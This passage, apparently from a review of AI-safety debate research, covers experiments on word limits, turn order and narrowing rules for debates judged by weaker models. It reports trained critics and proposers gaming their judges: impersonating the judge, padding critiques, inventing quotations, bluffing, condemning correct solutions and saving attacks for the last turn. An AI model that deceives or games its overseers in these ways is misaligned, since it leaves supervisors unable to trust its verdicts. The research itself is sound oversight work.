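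A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind compared debate across several kinds of task. Arnesen and colleagues summarise its results as good on reading comprehension but more muted on other tasks. In a talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the study had no positive results for debate on closed-book tests, in which a weaker model judged questions from general-knowledge and graduate-level science exams. However, George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller reported preliminary evidence in 2024 that GPT-3.5 could judge debates between GPT-4-level models on knowledge questions.

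These mixed results suggest that the accuracy figures for hidden stories shouldn't be applied to reasoning questions. The figures are most relevant when a supervisor could understand the evidence but has no time to read all of it, as with a long contract or a large collection of documents.

### What a successful experiment should show

Debate can improve judges' accuracy and still leave them wrong often. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes tests on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. The difference was clearly significant, with 448 sessions of each kind, but judges still got about three in ten claims wrong after a debate.

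In 2025, Barnes argued for a standard closer to OpenAI's old target of 90%. She wanted well-trained, well-informed judges to engage deeply with each debate, and researchers to ask whether the method gives the correct answer with very high reliability. She said that looking for a significant margin over a baseline requires many debates, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources.

A rough calculation supports her point. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, telling 84% from 74% takes about 250 sessions of each kind. A method that was right only three-quarters of the time would get twenty debates in a row right about once in 300 attempts. Twenty careful debates can therefore rule out a mediocre method, and a few failures are enough to show that a method falls short. But twenty debates are too few to distinguish a method that is right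 90% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time.

However, a high score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the questions may have been easy. Michael and colleagues also estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% on QuALITY, because some of the supposedly correct answers were arguable. The 88% that Khan and colleagues report may be close to the most their questions allow, but such questions can't establish the reliability that Barnes wanted.

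Researchers can raise accuracy by combining verdicts or discarding uncertain ones. Khan and colleagues found that pooling up to six human verdicts per question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to 95–98%. Keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence gave 94% accuracy on the 65% of cases that remained. Both methods work well against scattered mistakes but don't help much against a tactic that misleads most judges and leaves them confident, and training would reinforce that kind of tactic.

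A more informative measure of debate as a training method is whether judges become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues found that they did, while more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The four-point gain found by Arnesen and colleagues also suggests that better debaters make judges more accurate, although they consider the earlier trend ambiguous for the strongest models. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy.

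None of these trends has been tested on debaters that have trained hard to deceive. Radhakrishnan's results come from the first 50 steps of reinforcement learning. Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two rounds, on about 1,250 questions in each. Khan and colleagues' debaters had no debate training, and their previous training for honesty and helpfulness left them prone to concede when defending a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues had the most capable liars, but they acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. They thought that finding such strategies might require AI systems that could already debate well. Training runs in 2026 began to put more pressure on debaters.

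## Limits on how much a debater may write

Kenton and colleagues put their debaters under more training pressure than earlier experimenters had. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic soon learned to win on almost every problem by writing much longer critiques. The study's encouraging accuracy figures come from later runs, in which the critic lost reward if its critique exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words.

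### Why length helps a misleading argument

A critic with unlimited space can raise many objections, and under the one-flaw rule only one of them has to succeed. Suppose a solution is correct and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting any single false objection. If the judge's errors are independent, a critic who raises ten false objections wins about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real errors are probably not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a judge who examines every objection equally carefully can still reach the wrong verdict more often as the number of objections grows.

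A debater defending a wrong solution can hide the faulty step by making the solution longer. A judge with time to check ten steps at random has a 50% chance of checking the faulty one in a solution of twenty steps, but only a 10% chance in a solution of a hundred.

Kenton and colleagues give an example from a model they trained without a critic. In the problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during a day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The model answered 128, counting only the orders in which letter 9 is typed first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be finished, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The model then wrote several more paragraphs in which an imaginary opponent and an imaginary judge approve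 the reasoning, and the real judge accepted the answer.

About 90% of solutions impersonated the judge or the critic by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge never changed.

Some AI judges also prefer text just because it is longer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five AI judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers,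 at −0.12.

Reward models, which developers train to score answers, can instead prefer concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Four picked the correct answer more often when it was the concise one. The fifth, an older type of model called DeBERTa, picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge before assuming that long critiques will sway it.

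*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong. It also cites the explanation that longer answers tend to win mainly because they contain more information. If so, a judge can't easily learn to ignore length, because extra information is often a good reason to prefer an answer.

A judge's bias towards length can do more harm in training than in ordinary evaluation, because a critic that learns to exploit it can do so in every debate. In *AudioJudge* (2025), the AI judges of spoken answers preferred the longer of two equally rated answers, but this hardly changed their ranking of the systems under test, because the bias mattered mainly in close cases.

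### How the DeepMind experiment worked

The debaters were two copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of them. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

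The proposer's solution could be any length, but the critic's prompt set a word limit. The judge then voted eight times. The proposer's reward was *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, minus a penalty for any words over the limit.

The penalty rose in proportion to the excess. For a critique of *n* words under a limit of *L*, the critic's reward was

1 − *r* − *λ* × max(0, *n* − *L*),

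where *λ* is the price of each extra word. One vote is worth 0.125, so going over the limit pays only if the extra words win votes worth more than they cost. If *λ* is too small, a critic can treat the penalty as a fee and keep writing.

The penalty mattered because training overrode other instructions to the critic. The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", to confirm correct solutions, and to stop after making one decisive point. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic whose prompt simply asked for the strongest case against the solution.

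### What happened with and without a limit

| Training set-up | Runs | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Critic with a word limit | 4, pooled | 74.7% |
| Critic with no word limit | preliminary | no figure published |
| Rewards from the answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that accuracy collapsed in the runs without a limit. A likely reason is that a judge who rejects almost every solution gives the proposer about the same low reward for right and wrong answers, so training does little to favour the right ones.

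With a limit, the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy that the proposer lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is sensitive to small changes because the whole gap is under five points and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

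It is also unclear how much of the lasting accuracy came from the critic. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training might therefore explain some of the delay in reward hacking. However, matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that neither player improved much after about 40% of training, and accuracy held up long after that point.

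These figures compare a word-limited critic with no critic, so they do not measure the effect of the limit itself. The claim that a limit is necessary rests on the preliminary runs, for which Kenton and colleagues give no accuracy curves, win rates or number of repetitions. They blame the judge's bias towards length, but they report no test in which the judge saw short and long versions of the same critique. The critics could also have won by packing in more objections. The cause matters because a less biased judge would be less swayed by padding but could still be misled by a long list of false objections.

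Kenton and colleagues give no separate figures for the limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They appear to have run each limit once and used a fourth run to test a different prompt. They combined the results because, they say, training and peak accuracy looked similar at all three limits and the runs varied about as much as repeated runs without a critic. The only difference they describe is that critics with 150 words became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The experiment doesn't show how far above 150 words the limit must be before the critic starts to win regardless of the solution.

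These limits are not unusually tight. In 2019, OpenAI allowed 350 characters, or about 60 words. Debaters were still evasive under OpenAI's limit, but the DeepMind critic had nothing to evade, because it wrote only once and nobody questioned it. Researchers also limit length to keep readers' attention. Carro and colleagues, whose judges included 507 members of the public, told debaters to stay within 100 words per turn for this reason.

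### Why the limit applies only to the critique

The word limit did not cover the critic's private reasoning, which could be any length. The critic could therefore search the whole solution, test several suspicions and discard the ones that failed, while the judge read only the finished critique. A limit on private reasoning would have made the critic worse at finding flaws without making its critiques any less misleading.

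The drawback is that the judge can't see how the critic reached its objection. A critic may privately find no error and still tell the judge that there is one. The prompt that asked for the strongest case instructed a critic that found no error to avoid saying the solution was correct, and to point the judge to the part that most needed checking.

The proposer's solution had no word limit, although long solutions can hide mistakes too. Only the solution matters after training, so a limit that made solutions worse would damage the product. The judge also needs to see enough working to check the answer.

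In a separate experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues restricted how the proposer could write solutions. The proposer had to use numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. This is some evidence against restricting solutions, but the experiment changed layout and length together and did not test a limit on total length alone.

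In the debates, the critic seems to have restrained the proposer's writing. Late in training, solutions still relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but they did not show the hacking seen without a critic, such as pretending to be the judge. Padding a solution is a poor strategy when an opponent will read all of it looking for mistakes. No opponent checked the critique this way, because the proposer had no chance to reply. This is one reason the critic needed a length limit and the proposer did not.

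### What a short critique can explain

One printed debate shows how much a critic can do in about 70 words. The problem is to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8. If one of them is *E*, the product is *E*(8 − *E*), which gets smaller as *E* moves away from 4. The proposer proved that *E* can't be below about 3.62 and calculated that the product at that value is about 15.86.

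The critic correctly objected that *E* can never equal 3.62, because a certain equation would need three positive solutions at that value and has only one. The lowest value *E* can reach is about 3.81, so the smallest product is about 15.97. The proposer had treated a bound as a value that *E* could reach. This mistake is easy to miss because the bound itself is valid.

The critique states the decisive fact about the equation without proving it. The judge proved it during a very long evaluation with several detours, then rejected the solution. The critic could be brief because the judge was able to supply the missing proof.

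A false objection can also fit within the limit. In another debate, the critic claimed in about 80 words that a correct solution contradicted itself in its treatment of a special case. It called this the "single, outcome-changing error", the same phrase used in the genuine critique. The judge redid the algebra and rejected the objection. In both debates, the limit left the judge with few claims to check, and the judge was capable enough to check them.

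A length limit does more harm when the judge can't supply the missing steps. Kenton and colleagues concede that it may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error with the depth or nuance that would have helped the judge. A critic who needs 400 words to explain a real flaw but has only 100 must leave out part of the explanation or choose a simpler objection. The simpler objection may be false, but training will still reinforce it if it wins more votes.

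The rule for deciding these debates makes this worse. The judge votes on whether the final answer is right, and a flawed argument can still reach a right answer. A critic who exposes a flaw may therefore also have to show that it changes the answer, or else leave the judge to solve the problem independently.

A further experiment suggests that explaining a flaw to the judge is harder than finding it. The researchers stopped training the proposer and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely. A tight word limit could be another cause, but they report no comparison of different limits in this experiment.

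Short turns also leave less room to define terms, so they make ambiguous claims more likely.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The researchers also ran debates with a judge that could do much less checking, because they turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic mostly bluffed, even though its own word limit still applied. The critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis.

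Adding a third turn, in which the proposer could rebut the critique under the same kind of word limit, made up for much of this, raising accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a single critique. Both accuracy and the judge's reliability were highest with a critique and a rebuttal, lower with only a critique, and lowest with neither. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference, apparently because that judge was already performing well.

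In one printed example, the proposer had correctly solved a problem involving the function ln(*t*)/*t*. Without naming an error, the critic asked the judge to look carefully at how the proposer had differentiated the function, which made a routine step sound suspicious. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained what followed from it, and the judge accepted the solution.

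The extra turn did not make the debaters more honest in tone. Proposers answered with bold type, capitals and accusations of their own. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement in verdicts a tentative positive sign, but say they had hoped the players would learn different behaviour. A program like the one that checks story quotations would at least catch the invented quotations, by searching the solution for the quoted words.

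### Fast speech in American policy debate

People who compete for years under a fixed limit can learn to fit more into it, as in American policy debate. In this school and college contest, two teams of two argue for and against a proposal, and each speech has a time limit. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitor, describes speakers who read at about 300 words a minute to make as many arguments as possible. At that speed, an eight-minute speech contains about 2,400 words, roughly twice as many as at a conversational pace.

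Speakers do this because judges tend to penalize a team for leaving an argument unanswered. Each extra argument takes a few seconds to make and forces the opponents to spend time on a reply. The speeches stay within the time limit, but the judge has twice as much to follow. Experienced judges cope by taking notes in shorthand, while a newcomer may understand very little.

David Africa, a former champion in other styles of debate, comments on the post that people speak very quickly because judges reward it. He says he has seen something similar in his own experiments with AI debate. Another former competitor, who now works on AI debate, says the most competitive formats have almost no rules left apart from the two sides, the speech times and the announced topic, and that teams often don't debate the topic.

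A word limit prevents this trick, because reading faster doesn't let a debater use more words. But a debater can still pack more into each word with abbreviations, symbols and jargon. The former competitor asks whether AI debaters with a limit on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, would develop a more compact language that people don't use. A model serving as judge might follow such language when a human judge couldn't, and developers auditing the debates would then struggle to tell what had persuaded the judge.

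Kenton and colleagues report no such language among their critics. The critics instead used bold type and capitals, which use up no words. Formatting can influence AI judges even more than length. When Soumik showed judges the same content with and without formatting such as headings and bold type, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.72 in favour of the formatted version, three times its score for length. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Developers could remove the formatting before the judge reads a critique, which would restrict the critic much less than a tighter word limit.

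## Turn order, number of turns and the advantage of speaking last

A word limit restricts how much a debater can fit into a turn, but still nobody can answer the last turn. Debate researchers call the benefit of writing last the last-mover advantage. Its size depends partly on whether the debaters write one after the other or at the same time.

In a sequential debate, each player sees everything written so far. If each has three turns, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's turns, while the first speaker can answer only two of the second's. In a simultaneous debate, the players write each turn without seeing what the other is writing, so with three turns each, each player can answer two of the other's.

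Speaking last, when the opponent can't reply, helps a debater with a bad argument more than one with a good argument. Suppose a true objection persuades the judge 80% of the time without a reply and 70% of the time after one, while a false objection persuades the judge 60% of the time without a reply and 20% after one. By waiting until the last turn, an honest critic gains ten percentage points and a dishonest critic gains forty. The last speaker can also abandon its earlier position, because the opponent has no turn left to point out the contradiction.

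### Which speaker judges favour

Some AI judges strongly favour whoever speaks last. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged British Parliamentary debates, which have four teams, two on each side. It always picked one of the two teams from the second half of the debate, usually the last to speak. The suggested explanation is that this team can refute the others without facing a reply. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 also favoured the side that finished the debate. However, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer whichever option came second in its prompt, so the closing arguments may explain little of this preference.

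*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two turn orders. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, with three turns each and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In sequential debates, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show how often the wrong answer won.

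Part of the second speaker's advantage may also come from how sides were chosen. Before each sequential debate, one model chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it. Models tended to choose the side the judge would like, which meant arguing against their own beliefs, and they were less persuasive when they did so. If the model that chose usually spoke first, this would have helped the second speaker. The result still led Carro and colleagues to use simultaneous turns in their 2026 experiment.

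An earlier Google DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), found that switching between simultaneous and sequential turns had little effect on the judge's accuracy. The judge could still favor whoever speaks last, because this bias can average out across debates. If the honest side wins 80% of debates when it speaks second and 60% when it speaks first, and each happens half the time, the judge's accuracy is 70%, the same as if the honest side won 70% in either order. The bias can't average out this way in proposer–critic debate, because the critic always speaks after the proposer.

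With human judges, speaking first may help too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) cites research on anchoring, the tendency to interpret later information in light of what came first. In legal cases, an early account of events can dominate even when later evidence should change the assessment. Giving a disadvantaged side the last word therefore won't always make a debate fair.

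### What critics learned to do with the last turn

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues published a training experiment that shows what a critic can learn to do when it speaks last. Kenton and colleagues discuss it as concurrent with their own work. Wells and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to play both proposer and critic in debates about the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. In some runs the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and in others it was Qwen3-30B-A3B as it was before this training.

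In the two-turn version, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. The four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both versions.

Solutions to problems held back from training became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, both versions of debate finished between consultancy and training on the answer key, as expected. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. That judge could already separate right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

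However, the judge's verdicts got worse. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language whether or not it had found an error. The change was slower and milder with the stronger judge. In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to approve the solution in its first turn and condemn it in its last, so the proposer had nothing to answer in its only rebuttal.

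Solutions can improve under such a judge because the proposer learns from differences in reward. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns five times as much reward on average. Solutions stop improving if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything.

Wells and colleagues blamed two features of the rules. The critic was rewarded for getting a solution rejected but not for being honest, and it spoke last. Both versions of the debate had both features, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

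The team cautioned that the published comparison used a single random seed, meaning one run of each set-up, and that they had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. They also lacked some useful baselines, such as a critic that does not train. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters' model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. These caveats mostly affect the comparison between training methods. The critic's behaviour is better supported because it appeared with both judges.

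### Simultaneous turns and equal duties

Barnes and colleagues meant their symmetrical rules to remove first- and last-mover advantages too. The players write their arguments at the same time, and then their objections to each other's arguments, so neither can see the other's case before writing its own. Under these rules, a critic would have to defend a position that the opponent could attack.

Players can still save an attack for the end when turns are simultaneous. Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now studies AI debate, points this out in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. If both players hold back their best objections until the final turn, the debate is fair, but the judge learns little because nobody tests those objections. Objections can also go unanswered under the 2020 rules. Players normally have to concede or challenge each one,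 but they can do neither in the last permitted round, so the judge must assess the objections unaided.

The judge also has to read one debater's text after the other's. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had both debaters write at the same time but always showed the judge the critic's speech second. Researchers can remove this difference in position by showing the judge both orders and averaging the verdicts, but this requires twice as many judgements.

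Giving both debaters equal duties is harder when the question is open-ended, because the critic needs its own solution to defend. Elasky and colleagues tried debates between two proposers and gave up on them. If the judge scored each player only on the quality of its final answer, the players had no reason to engage with each other.

### A ban on new arguments in closing turns

American policy debate deals with the last word differently. Each of the four speakers gives a long constructive speech, which sets out arguments, and later a shorter rebuttal. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in the rebuttals, so a team can't save its best attack for the end. The speaking order also changes halfway through. The team opposing the proposal gives the last constructive speech and the first rebuttal, so the team defending the proposal gives the final rebuttal.

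This puts the defending team at a disadvantage, because it must answer two opposing speeches in a row. In school debates, its next speaker has five minutes to reply to 13 minutes of argument.

Elasky suggests a version of the ban for free-text AI debate. Each side would have to set out its whole case in its first speech, and any later argument would have to respond directly to something new. Developers would train or prompt the judge to ignore everything else. This would counter a critic that approves a solution and later condemns it, but it would do nothing in a two-turn debate, where the critic has only one turn.

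The judge would have to decide which arguments are new, and a dishonest debater could present a new attack as a clarification of an old one. An honest critic that noticed a real flaw late could not use it, and a judge who enforced the rule strictly would have to accept the solution even after reading a correct explanation of why it is wrong.

Debaters can also still use misleading rhetoric when new material is banned. Liu and colleagues had people judge AI-written debates about detective stories, in which closing turns could reinterpret the evidence but not add to it. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments and closing turns to use tactics such as jargon, logical fallacies and extra length. Among 369 participants, this shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed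 at least one of six AI judges, so typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect. The experiment also didn't measure the effect of the closing turns alone.

### A penalty for unfounded criticism

Wells and colleagues suggested simultaneous final statements as one remedy. They also suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer could show that a criticism was unfounded. This would give the critic a reason to be honest, which changing the turn order alone does not.

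Suppose a critic gains 1 if its objection succeeds and loses *k* if the proposer exposes it as unfounded. If it expects to succeed with probability *p*, attacking pays only when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k* > 0, or *p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

With a penalty of 3, the critic should attack only if it is more than 75% sure of succeeding. That would discourage bluffing, but it would also stop a critic from raising a real flaw that it suspects but can't prove.

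The rule also needs someone to decide which criticisms are unfounded. Without an answer key, the decision falls to the same judge the critic may have misled. The proposer would have a reason to call every criticism unfounded, including the correct ones, and would need a turn after the critique to do so, which would give the proposer the last word.

Developers could instead reward a critic for honestly agreeing with a correct solution. But when Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, the results were no better than with no critic at all.

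### The case against adding rules

David Africa, also commenting on the post about policy debate, argues that researchers need a strong justification for each role or rule they add. He expects AI debates to look very different from human ones after heavy training. Self-play is easiest to analyse when copies of a model play the same game from similar positions. Special roles make it harder to work out which strategies will win, and may weaken the benefit of self-play. The post's author replied that researchers could test the more elaborate rules alongside a simpler protocol.

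The objection applies to some of these remedies more than others. A penalty that only the critic can incur and a ban that affects only later speakers make the players less alike, while simultaneous turns and equal duties make them more alike. Proposer–critic debate is already asymmetrical, so anyone who uses it has accepted some of the difficulty Africa describes. Another option is to let either player give up part of its reward for a further round, which keeps the rules symmetrical.

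### Rebuttals when the models are not training

If the problem is that nobody can answer the last turn, adding more turns might help. Elasky and colleagues tested this with models that were not being trained. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic stated whether it agreed and why. Full debates then continued with two rounds of simultaneous speeches. In opening-only debates, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement.

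They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Plain accuracy can make a judge that accepts everything look better than it is. In one set of consultancies, the judge always agreed with the consultant and was right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | With rebuttals | Opening only |
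|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 |
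| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 |

Scores were higher with rebuttals in four rows and lower in the other four, and the average difference was less than half a point on a 100-point scale. In the preprint on logic and programming, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases for the pairings that benefited from debate.

Extra speeches did more harm when nobody opposed them. In mathematics, letting a consultant keep defending its solution lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points, and in the transcripts the consultant seemed to be talking the judge into agreement. Khan and colleagues had found the opposite with stories the judge could not read, where extra rounds helped consultancy but not debate. The results probably differ because further rounds about a hidden story give the judge more of the text, while further rounds about a visible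 solution mostly add advocacy.

These debates were a weak test of the advantage of speaking last, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to save an attack for the end. One commenter on the post objected that the setup was closer to an elaborate grading system than to adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agree that it was not adversarial, and say their results do not measure the value of rebuttals during training. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* had also found no benefit from more turns, but suggested that trained debaters might learn to use them better.

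### Rebuttals when the proposer is trying to win

Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), they imitated it by generating many texts and selecting the ones that did best with the judge:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.
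2. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judges each exchange. Its probability of answering that the solution is correct becomes the score.
3. The researchers average each solution's scores across its critiques. To imitate a stronger critic, they give more weight to the critiques that lower the score most.
4. They then favour the solutions with the highest averages and check how often these are correct.

Best-of-*n* selection means drawing *n* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. A solution that beats all but the best few has a good chance of surviving. If it ranks *r*-th from the bottom among *N* solutions, the probability of selecting it is

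(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The researchers can therefore increase the pressure on either player by raising *n*, without generating new texts. The initial texts cost about $500 per question, and the main experiment covered only 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs written in the Lean language.

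Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs. The gains on programming and puzzles were larger than those from giving the proposer a similar amount of extra thinking text.

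Selecting the most damaging critiques barely changed the accuracy of the chosen solutions. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

One published example shows why a more persuasive critic may not be more accurate. A program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point on a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. For two arms of length one, the proposed formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 and said that the formula happened to work in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critique said that the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The formula is wrong, but the true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first endpoint, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other.

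### How both results can hold

Elasky and colleagues measured yes-or-no verdicts on solutions that nobody had selected for their effect on the judge. Arcadia Alignment ranked 50 solutions by score and favoured the highest, including any that had fooled the judge. A rebuttal that raises the judge's confidence from 55% to 70% doesn't change a yes-or-no verdict, but it can move a solution up the ranking. A rebuttal may therefore improve a training reward even if it seems useless for yes-or-no verdicts.

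Arcadia Alignment's critic also had to attack every solution, even correct ones, and wrote without private reasoning. It made more false accusations than a critic that could reason privately first and was allowed to agree, so the rebuttals had more to correct. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that rebuttals helped only when a weakened judge faced a bluffing critic.

Some of the gain also comes from averaging. Even the unselected critic in Arcadia Alignment's experiment represents the average of 50 critiques, and when rebuttals are included, each solution's score is based on 1,000 exchanges. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that averaging over more critiques and rebuttals had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging ones had little effect except on programming problems with rebuttals. A developer who generates only one critique and one rebuttal per solution shouldn't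 expect the same improvement.

The two groups that studied optimisation disagree about whether the critic needs to train. Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic was good enough on most questions. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer was no more accurate with an untrained critic than with no critic, and was sometimes less accurate. Best-of-*n* selection may not show why training the critic matters, because it treats each question separately. A proposer in training can learn one trick that defeats a fixed critic on every question. A critic that trains alongside the proposer may learn to counter it.

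## Narrowing the debate to one disputed claim

A debater who writes free text can respond to an objection by changing the subject, no matter how researchers set the length and order of turns. Barnes and colleagues designed their 2020 rules to prevent this. Debaters split their arguments into separate claims, object to each other's claims, and devote each new round to one objection from the round before. The dispute should shrink until the judge can settle it without expert knowledge, and whoever wins that last dispute wins the debate.

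### The 2020 rules

At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. In the first round, these are the two competing answers. A depth limit sets how many further rounds the debaters may start. Each round then has the following steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims that support the debater's position, and the position and claims together may take up at most 250 characters.
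2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument. An objection can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together. A debater may raise as many objections as it can fit into another 250 characters.
3. If the depth limit allows another round, each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the depth limit falls by one.
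5. If the debaters have conceded every objection, or no rounds remain, the judge decides.

The judge decides whether the claim and the objection together are more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. If they are, the debater defending the objection wins.

Because 250 characters is only about 40 words, debaters can number a piece of text and refer to it by that number later. Instead of making an argument, a debater can also question an earlier copy of the opponent, for example to establish the meaning of a term.

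### What each step takes away from an evasive debater

A dishonest debater must write down the claims that lead from the most convincing part of its case to its conclusion, so it can no longer just repeat that part. If it leaves out a claim, the honest debater can object that the remaining ones don't support the conclusion. Both debaters build an argument, so the dishonest one can't make the whole debate follow its own breakdown of the problem.

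Objections are harder to avoid than questions. In OpenAI's iceberg exchange, the honest debater asks about ice of uneven density. It could instead object that uneven density makes no difference to the water level. The opponent would then have to concede or challenge the objection, and couldn't postpone that choice by pretending to be confused or asking a question in return.

Conceding the objection can leave the debater's conclusion without support, as in the two-bullet example. If the debater challenges the objection instead, the whole debate depends on whether the objection is wrong. Once the next round begins, the dishonest debater's other claims help it only if they bear on the disputed one, however convincing they were. It can still try to change what the disputed claim means, but the rules on questioning earlier copies are meant to prevent this.

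### Why the dishonest debater chooses where to continue

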